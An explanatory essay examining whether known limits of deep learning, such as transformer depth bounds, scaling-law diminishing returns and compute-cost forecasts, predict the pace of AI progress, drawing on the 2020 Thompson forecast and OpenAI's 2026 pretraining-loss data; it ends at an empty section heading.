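# Do the limits of current deep learning predict the pace of AI progress?

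## What counts as a limit, and how a limit could predict progress

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers train large neural networks on data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use it, and most of the progress in AI since about 2010 has come from it. Since the 1960s, researchers have argued that neural networks have fundamental limits, and many have forecast from those limits that progress would slow or stop. Such a forecast can be wrong even when the limit is real, so the two should be examined separately.

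### How the systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and passes them through a series of layers to produce other numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero.

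Training adjusts the network's weights. A program compares the network's output with the desired output and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats many times on fresh examples. People don't write the resulting rules by hand, and often can't read them off the finished network.

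Most language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a step called attention updates the numbers that represent each token using those of the tokens before it, with more weight on the relevant ones. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps the network can do in a row before it outputs a token. Several proofs about what transformers cannot do start from this limit.

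Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't require text to copy. The model makes attempts, a checker rewards good results such as a correct answer or a passed test, and the updates make successful attempts more likely. This second stage produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it use that knowledge.

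### Five kinds of limit

A principled limit is a bound that follows from how a method works, shown by a proof or by a stable law. A fault of one model does not count, since the next model may lack it. Such limits arise in different places:

- What a network can represent: a network with a single layer of weights cannot compute whether exactly one of two switches is on.
- What training can find: weights exist that tell whether a secret selection of bits contains an odd number of ones, but gradient descent gets almost no signal leading to them.
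- What the data can teach: text written before 2020 does not contain the result of the 2024 US election.
- What the training objective rewards: an exam with no credit for a blank and no penalty for a wrong answer rewards guessing.
- What money and hardware allow: if halving the error takes 16 times the computing power, halving it four times takes 65,536 times.

Limits differ in how firmly they hold. A proof about what a network can represent holds permanently, provided its assumptions fit the network in question. Limits based on the data and computing power required usually rest on a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss or error as a function of model size, data and computing power. A better training method can shift the whole curve. Escaping one kind of limit also doesn't remove the others. Even if a proof shows that suitable weights exist, training may never reach them.

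### Measuring the pace

A forecast that progress will slow needs some measure of progress. Three are in common use.

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true next token of text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(true token)

where N is the number of tokens. A model that gives the true token a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 on it; at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. Lower is better. The figure depends on the text chosen (the series that OpenAI published in November 2026 uses computer code), and, as Raschka points out, it measures prediction and not success at tasks, though the two have tended to move together. It also leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by scaling up pretraining, scores 137 on the capability index described next, while the company's earlier reasoning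 model o1 scores 142.

That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. The underlying model is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. With α at 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer fits all the capabilities and difficulties together. The published numbers are then a matter of convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By this measure progress sped up: Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The index can register only what benchmarks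 test, and people tend to write benchmarks that separate the models of the day.

The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, records which ones the model completes, and finds the length at which the model's success rate equals the chosen probability. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) bases plans on the rate since 2024, a doubling every four months, but distrusts the earlier figures because very short tasks are hard to time accurately. A 50% success rate is far below the reliability that most jobs require, and tasks that a program can score are tidier than most work.

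A deeper objection to all three measures is that none has a natural unit. Ten degrees of warming is roughly the same amount of heating anywhere on the temperature scale, but nobody knows whether ten ECI points, or one doubling of the time horizon, is the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The ECI's spacing comes from the assumed shape of σ, and other S-shaped curves would fit the benchmark results about as well. Over the same years, the ECI has climbed roughly in a straight line while time horizons have grown exponentially, so the pace looks quite different depending on which chart a reader sees. The two measures also aren't fully independent evidence of the 2024 speed-up, because the choice of tests could have distorted both. The measures rank models well but are much less reliable for judging the size of the gaps between them. "Progress will slow" is therefore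 nearly untestable until the forecaster names a measure, a value and a date.

### From a limit to a forecast

The argument from limits usually runs as follows, often with some of the steps left unspoken:

1. Method M cannot do X.
2. The leading AI systems use M.
3. So the leading systems cannot do X.
4. Further progress requires X.
5. So progress will slow.

Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* gives a compressed version of this argument. It lists several results about transformers, including GPT-4's score of 59% on three-digit multiplication, and concludes that the architecture behind every frontier system "has a ceiling, and the ceiling is proved". But the multiplication score is a measurement of one model from 2023, not a theorem. Even where there is a theorem, steps 3 and 4 need separate support.

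If a language model cannot multiply long numbers but can call a calculator, the limit doesn't cover the system as people actually use it. The theorem, if there is one, concerns the network working alone. With a calculator, the network only has to identify that the question calls for multiplication, copy the digits correctly and copy the answer back. Step 1 is therefore still true, but step 3 is false. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI (2025)) lists calculators among the tools that language models already use.

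The next consideration is the scale at which the limit takes effect. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, so 9 for three-digit numbers and 400 for twenty-digit ones. A network of fixed depth must fail once n is large enough. The theorem holds whether that happens at four digits, where users will quickly notice, or at four thousand, where hardly anyone will.

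A workaround restores a missing ability by changing something outside the limit's assumptions, and it takes some resources. A calculator call takes almost none. Without a calculator, the model can write out its working, which for twenty-digit numbers means hundreds of lines, any of which could contain an error. This takes more computation but is still feasible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a real case: models became sharply better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step, whereas making models larger had not brought a similar gradual gain. The same report warns that such jumps are hard to foresee, which makes it harder to forecast progress from what a method cannot yet do.

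Finally, a limit can slow progress only if that progress depends on the missing ability. An AI bookkeeper needs to multiply, but an AI that translates novels doesn't, so it could keep improving for years without learning to multiply.

To judge whether a limit predicts slower progress, we need to ask whether it applies to the system as used, at what scale it takes effect, how hard it is to work around, and whether progress depends on the ability it restricts. These questions look easy in the toy example because reliable calculators existed long before anyone needed to connect one to a language model. No comparable tool exists for judging whether a business plan is sound. When an ability has no ready-made substitute, a workaround may take years of research, and a forecast of a slowdown can then be right.

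### Who thinks the limits matter

Early in 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly, AI that matches people at everything) were coming into view, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AGI might arrive as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that scaling up language models alone would not produce human-level AI. Fortune (2025), which reported all three views, said that predictions like Altman's and Amodei's help to justify enormous spending on hardware. A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Fortune (2026) found AI leaders still divided over how close current models were to human intelligence. In November 2026 the disagreement extended to scaling itself. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the latest report of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI held that scaling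 was hitting limits. Less than two weeks later, Raschka interpreted OpenAI's new loss data as evidence that pretraining had not levelled off.

Sceptics differ in what they reject. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. The essay grants their premise that AGI needs a new paradigm but disputes the conclusion they draw from it. It estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if t years have already passed, the chance of waiting more than s further years is t/(t + s). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine more years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance on the scale of deep learning,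 which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches one in four after about five years.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that needing a new paradigm means AGI is far away. But the estimate is fragile because it depends on which past discovery is used as the milestone. The essay's list includes the multi-layer network of 1967, and if AGI needs something that basic, the same formula gives only a one-in-four chance of finding it within about twenty years. The essay also predicts that labs would find a replacement within months if scaling stalled, because proposals already exist. That may be right, but it assumes that one of the proposals works.

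### What surveys of experts show

The survey that sceptics cite most often comes from the AAAI report. Among those who answered the relevant question, 76% judged that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey drew 475 people, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which themes to answer; according to AAAI, slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* therefore did not quite accurately report the result as 76% of all 475. It also presented the result as a verdict on large language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

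The bigger difficulty is that the question doesn't specify a date. A respondent who expects one new idea to lead to AGI in 2030 could still answer "very unlikely". The answers are relevant to steps 1 to 3 of the argument above, but people quote them as if they established step 5.

Surveys that do ask for dates have produced unstable answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. The term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey in 2023 gave 2047, thirteen years earlier. The review adds that rewording the question changes the answers substantially.

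The largest later exercise is a standing panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI lab heads' claims that superintelligence was imminent. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more. Because experts disagree this much on a single question, the median is a weak guide to dates.

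### Planning around a known weakness

Limits would be worth studying even if they had no bearing on the pace of progress. Someone who knows that a model cannot multiply can use a calculator instead, which is useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. False statements by language models are a more serious example. AAAI reported that most scientists were pessimistic about solving the problem soon, and described what developers can do in the meantime, such as having the system retrieve documents before it answers and checking its output.

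A proof can make that kind of planning more precise. If some rate of false answers, leaked personal data or unsafe behaviour will remain after any training of a given type, a hospital or a bank has no reason to wait for the next model to remove it, and good reason to pay now for checks and ways to contain the damage. But precautions based on a theorem about the network alone may guard against a failure that the full system no longer has, and miss new failures introduced by the system's tools.

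## The 2020 forecast that computing costs would stall deep learning

In July 2020 Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three co-authors forecast that deep learning would soon become too expensive to improve. They argued that each further cut in a network's error rate takes so much more computation than the last that at some point nobody can pay for it. Thompson told the AI news site Synced (2020) that the idea came from talks in which even big technology companies described models "overflowing their available resources".

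### Why flexible models are expensive

A traditional statistical model uses a few variables that experts have picked. A neural network has to learn from data which variables matter, and it needs far more weights to do that. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a simulation in which 1,000 variables might affect an outcome but only 10 do. A model that starts with the right 10 reaches a certain accuracy after 15 observations. A model that has to estimate all 1,000 needs 1,500 observations to reach the same accuracy, or 175 if it is penalized for each variable it uses. A model with nine right variables and one wrong one learns quickly but then stops improving, no matter how much data it gets. A more flexible model avoids that limit but needs much more data and computation.

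The argument then goes from data to computation:

1. The typical error of an estimate from n examples shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n. Dividing the error by k therefore takes k² times as many examples.
2. The number of weights has to grow in line with the number of examples. Noisy Student, the best image classifier at the time, had 480 million weights for 1.2 million labelled images.
3. Training cost is proportional to weights × examples, because every example passes through the whole network. It therefore grows as n².
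4. With k² times as many examples, the cost grows by (k²)² = k⁴.

Step 2 is the weakest. Networks with more weights than examples work well, but that doesn't prove that the number of weights must grow with the amount of data. Research on language models in 2022 did find that the two should grow in equal proportion, which is enough for step 3. The paper calls its result a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The result is also a minimum, so real systems could need more.

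### The power they estimated from published results

Real systems needed far more computation. Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in text) and machine translation. They had the most data for ImageNet, a collection of photographs each given one of 1,000 labels. If performance is defined as one divided by the error rate, computation on ImageNet grew as the ninth power of performance. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9.

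That estimate used the number of operations in one pass through the network. Few papers on the other tasks reported this, so the authors also multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time. This second measure gave an exponent of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering, and around 50 for the other three tasks. The differences matter a great deal when someone wants to halve an error rate:

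| Exponent | Where it comes from | Computation needed to halve the error | Cost, starting from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Theoretical minimum | 16 times | $16 million |
| 9 | ImageNet, operations per pass | 512 times | $512 million |
| 14 | ImageNet, chips × speed × time | 16,384 times | $16 billion |

Two real models fit the middle row fairly well. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) compared AlexNet, from 2012, with NASNet-A, from 2018, in the IEEE Spectrum article *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*. NASNet-A made half as many errors and used more than 1,000 times as much computation. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase, and the rest came from using more chips or running them longer.

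The estimates for the other tasks rest on little data. When Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues revised *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in 2022, they had 1,527 papers but could work out the hardware use of only 114 models. They fitted their new line for object detection to 20 data points, and its exponent was 16, compared with an exponent of about 50 in the 2020 version.

### The projections and the results

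The authors extended these lines to error rates that nobody had reached. The table gives three of their targets, with computation counted in arithmetic operations. COCO tests whether a model can find objects in photographs and draw boxes around them.

| Target | Projected in 2020 | Projected in 2022 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% error | 10²⁸ operations, $100 billion | 10²⁶ operations, $1 billion | 7.6% (2023) |
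| ImageNet, 1% error | 10³⁷ operations, $10²⁰ | 10³³ operations, $10¹⁶ | 7.6% (2023) |
| COCO, 30% error | 10³² operations, $10¹⁵ | 10²³ operations, $1 million | 36.7% (2022) |

The forecast's best-known figure, $100 billion, depends on the choice of exponent. With the fourteenth power, cutting the error from 11.5% in 2020 to 5% takes (11.5/5)¹⁴, or about 116,000, times as much computation, which matches the figure of 10⁵ in "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning." With the ninth power, it takes about 1,800 times as much and costs roughly $2 billion. The IEEE Spectrum article gives the ninth power together with the $100 billion, although that cost apparently comes from the fourteenth. The paper also fits an exponential curve, which describes the past data about as well but puts the cost of reaching 5% at $10¹⁹, a hundred million times higher. The data therefore can't support a precise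 forecast. The paper acknowledges the imprecision but treats the sums as so large that it hardly matters.

Apparently, no one has reached 5% error on ImageNet. *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported an error of 9.0% with a 2.1-billion-weight model that also writes captions and matches pictures to text. The lowest published figure appears to be the 7.6% in *OmniVec* (2023), from a network that learns from images, video, sound, text and 3D scans together. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, the trend of earlier years pointed to 5% by 2025, so progress on this benchmark fell behind its trend.

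Besides cost, wrong labels may help explain why models have not reached the forecast's target of 5% error on ImageNet. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. To get below 5% error on the original labels, a model would have to reproduce many of the annotators' mistakes. EfficientNet-L2, the network design behind Noisy Student, predates the forecast and already meets the target on photographs with a single label that the new annotators confirmed, with an error of 4.0%. This test is easier, because excluding disputed photographs also excludes some hard ones. But label mistakes matter on hard photographs too. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that roughly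 a third to a half of the best models' errors on difficult image sets were on pictures flagged as mislabelled.

Bad labels may also have distorted the exponent. The authors' formula lets the error fall all the way to zero, while a more realistic one has a floor:

error = floor + a × computation^(−b)

Nobody knows the true floor, but if it were 5%, halving the avoidable part of an 11.5% error, from 6.5 to 3.25 points, would lower the measured error only to 8.25%. If that step took 16 times the computation, as the fourth-power rule requires, fitting a formula without a floor would give an exponent of about 8. Thompson and colleagues took the gap between the fourth and ninth powers as a hint of undiscovered efficiency gains, but bad labels may explain some of it.

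The COCO projection failed more clearly. Within two years, the researchers had cut their projected cost of meeting the target from $10¹⁵, about ten times the yearly output of the world economy, to $1 million. The target still had not been met in 2022, when the best detector, DINO Swin-L, had an error of 36.7%.

### Cheaper methods

A cost projection can fail because someone finds a method that needs less computation, or because someone spends more than the forecaster thought possible. Results on ImageNet are a fairly clean example of the first. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) reports an error of 9.7% after about 110,000 core-hours of pretraining on Google's TPU-v4 chips, which is about 5 × 10²² operations at the chips' top speed. The steeper 2020 curve implies about 10²⁴ operations for the same error, about twenty times as many. The run used no more computation than the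 2020 projections gave for the 11.5% error of that time, though those projections are rounded to the nearest power of ten.

More data helped, as did better methods. The network was first trained on JFT-4B, a very large image collection. The best network of the same family trained without extra data had an error of 13.2%. A company that already owns such a collection can use this workaround cheaply, but a university laboratory may be unable to get the data at any price.

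### Greater willingness to pay

In 2021 Thompson and colleagues gave examples of companies that were already limiting their deep learning work because of cost. OpenAI had spent more than $4 million training its language model GPT-3, found a mistake in its procedure, and left it uncorrected because a second run would have cost too much. A European supermarket chain had dropped a deep learning system that markedly improved its sales predictions, because of the cost of training and running it.

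Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025, about four times the $100 billion used to illustrate that a 5% error rate would be unaffordable. Their plans for 2026, as Fortune listed them in October, add up to as much as $740 billion. The comparison with the $100 billion is loose, since capital spending covers buildings, power equipment and chips that serve customers. The $100 billion was for training a single model to recognise objects in photographs, and no one has spent close to that amount on this task.

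The money went mainly into general-purpose models, which the forecast barely covered. The 2022 revision excluded generative models of language and audio to keep to tests with exact right and wrong answers. The power law may well describe the cost of removing the last few errors from a fixed test. But companies decide what to spend based on what they expect a better model to earn, and a model that can also write software may be worth a large outlay even if its ImageNet score hardly improves. AI could keep advancing without reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, so even a correct forecast about that target would have been little guide to the pace of AI as a whole.

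Under a steep power law, more spending alone still reduces error only slightly. Raising spending from $410 billion to $740 billion buys 80% more computation if prices stay the same. If methods also stay the same and the exponent is nine, that lowers the error by only about 6%.

### Where the efficiency came from

Later work by Thompson's group suggests that the gains from more efficient methods are hard to separate from those from bigger computing budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To trace the source of that gain, they removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations improved efficiency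 by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data both help mainly in large training runs. When the group extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, these two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a log scale.

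If that is right, much of the efficiency that let deep learning avoid the costs forecast in 2020 was available only to those who kept increasing their computing budgets. But this extrapolates a long way from networks with at most 29 million weights. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted historical results instead of running new experiments, found that changes in how steeply performance improves with scale had contributed very little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also points out that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because they had large budgets. With less money, they might have found more methods that work at small scale.

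### The authors' escape clause

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay the sums in their tables. They wrote in 2020 that continued progress would need "dramatically more computationally-efficient methods", either within deep learning or outside it. A year later they wrote that the choice was to adapt or face "a future of much slower progress".

The outcome partly confirms the claim that progress would stall without more efficient methods. Methods did become more efficient, and the results on ImageNet and COCO would have cost far more if the old trends had held. But the claim could hardly have failed, because either a stall or rapid progress with better methods would have confirmed it. The forecast about timing was riskier. "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" also said that computing costs would "soon be constraining" and that progress on current lines was rapidly becoming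 unsustainable. That was wrong for AI as a whole, at least up to the end of 2026.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" estimated in 2020 that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, better algorithms alone would close the 10⁵-fold gap to a 5% error in fifteen years, and the 567-fold gap in the 2022 revision in a little over eight. The paper's own estimate therefore implied a delay rather than a stall, and the delay would be shorter if budgets also grew. Thompson and colleagues discounted the estimate because they suspected that better algorithms mostly reduced the computing power needed for existing performance and did less to improve the best results. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues later found that better algorithms produced the largest gains at the largest scales.

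## The reported plateau in pretraining and the 2026 loss data

The forecast by Thompson and colleagues relied on power laws for error rates on fixed tests. Pretraining loss also follows a power law, and from late 2024 some people concluded that language models had reached the flat part of that curve. This can be checked for one company, OpenAI, which published loss figures in November 2026. The figures show a long flat stretch and then a steep fall.

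### The scaling law

Researchers usually write the law as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty the word that follows "My sister's name is".

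In 2022, researchers at DeepMind obtained the five constants by training more than 400 models: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Making a model ten times larger divides the A term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and training it on ten times as much text divides the B term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The table applies these reductions to Chinchilla. Its last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the true next token.

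| Change from Chinchilla | Training computation | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times the weights | 10 times | 1.89 | 15.1% |
| 10 times the text | 10 times | 1.86 | 15.6% |
| 10 times both | 100 times | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 100 times both | 10,000 times | 1.75 | 17.3% |
| Infinite weights and text | Infinite | 1.69 | 18.5% |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 0.12, and the next by only about 0.06. These are the diminishing returns that sceptics have in mind, and as they continue, the loss approaches a floor of 1.69.

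Nobody knows exactly where the floor is. Epoch AI refitted the data from DeepMind's experiments in 2024 and estimated the floor, E, at about 1.82, which reduces Chinchilla's remaining room for improvement from 0.25 to 0.16. The floor also depends on the text, since code is more predictable than conversation.

The formula also assumes that the training method and the quality of the text are fixed. Better methods or better text change A and B, so a developer can reach the same loss with less computation. Patel and Han (2026) measured these gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with every combination of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined gain is about 44 times.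 Patel and Han compared the models on fairly easy question sets because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. They warn that careful selection of text probably helps small models more than large ones, and that better recipes may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

### The reports of a plateau

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters reported the same month that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

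People who spoke of a plateau could mean different things. Some may have meant that larger training runs no longer lowered the loss by as much as the scaling law predicts, which would mean the law had broken down. Others may have meant that the loss fell as predicted, but users hardly noticed the improvement or wouldn't pay what it cost. The scaling law gives some reason to expect this second outcome, since the gains it predicts become smaller and more expensive, so a model can disappoint commercially even when its loss is exactly what the law predicts.

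The claim was still current two years later, when Stanford's AI100 report of 10 November 2026 said that scaling was running short of data and affordable computing power. If the supply of text stops growing, D in the formula stops growing too, and the B term then sets a minimum loss however large the model becomes. If computing power becomes too expensive, N and D both stop growing. But neither shortage prevents a developer from lowering A and B.

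### OpenAI's loss record

Twelve days after the AI100 report, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, and that we should therefore track progress in prediction. He acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

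The record covers 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Base models are models that have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI uses private code because models trained on the internet have often seen public test questions, or close variants, so a good score may reflect memory. Private code avoids most of this problem.

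Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, gives the approximate values:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What happened at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 47% | A run of original results on open mathematical problems |
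| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet reached; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the models began solving them one after another, when their loss was about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research around 2027, with AI finding better pretraining algorithms in quick succession. He is arguing by analogy from a single field, and proofs take much less work to check than training methods.

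The 2026 loss data partly support reports of a plateau. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger and had a lower loss, as the scaling law predicts. The plateau is therefore weak evidence that scaling had stopped working. It fits better with OpenAI not releasing much larger models, either by choice or because its attempts to build them had failed.

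The loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

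The slope before 2026 also averages two quite different periods. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by 0.07 to 0.09 between 2022 and February 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for about that much. In a forecast, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

### What could have caused the fall

If computing power grows at a steady rate, the scaling law predicts that loss will fall by less each year. Suppose a developer quadruples its computing power every year and divides it sensibly between a larger model and more text. With DeepMind's exponents, the avoidable loss, L − E, then shrinks by about a fifth each year. Starting from 0.40, it would fall by 0.08 in the first year, 0.06 in the second and 0.05 in the third. A sevenfold acceleration needs some other explanation, such as a sudden jump in computing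 power, much better text or algorithms, or a measurement problem.

A jump in computing power could explain much of it, depending on the floor. With DeepMind's exponents, avoidable loss is proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is the computing power used in training. The computation needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 is then:

- about 3 times as much if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0;
- about 19 times if it is 0.5;
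- about 73 times if it is 0.6.

These figures are rough because the exponents come from ordinary text and 2022 methods. But a company that had delayed its large training runs for several years could plausibly manage an increase of roughly that size. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

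The LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks delay is the main explanation, calls it the null hypothesis, and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, it was also widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply all the accumulated improvements together and then use computing power it had previously been unable to use well. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, which is long enough for another very large training run, since outsiders usually put those at three to four months.

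The timing fits, and the explanation requires nothing unusual. gw doesn't claim to have proved it, and part of the evidence is industry hearsay. If it is right, the slope of 0.156 a year reflects a company catching up. Extending that slope far into 2027 would overstate the decline, because the loss would fall more slowly once OpenAI had used up the backlog. Another possible explanation is that AI helped with the research itself, which a later section discusses.

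*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect this difference if much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. Anthropic's progress in those years is also strong evidence against a general plateau, since a limit of the method should have affected both companies. But OpenAI's catching up can't explain why Anthropic's progress also seems to have sped up. The companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

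### Doubts about the measurement

The plotted loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token on a passage of 250 tokens, or 227.5 in total. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 227.5, but its loss per token rises to 1.01. Having 10% fewer tokens would therefore cancel the whole visible gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

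The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, so loss figures that aren't corrected for this would make the later models look worse than they are compared with GPT-4. Some of the flat stretch could therefore be an artefact of the change in tokenizer. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. All the models are tested on the same sample, so an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss, and much of the random error cancels when they are compared. But a small sample of one company's code can still favour models that happen to suit its style. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the graph's shape, but considers it possible.

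Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may fall faster than their loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of models with public weights on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, and switching between them made little difference to his results. This makes the objection less worrying, though OpenAI's training mix may differ.

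### When loss and capability diverge

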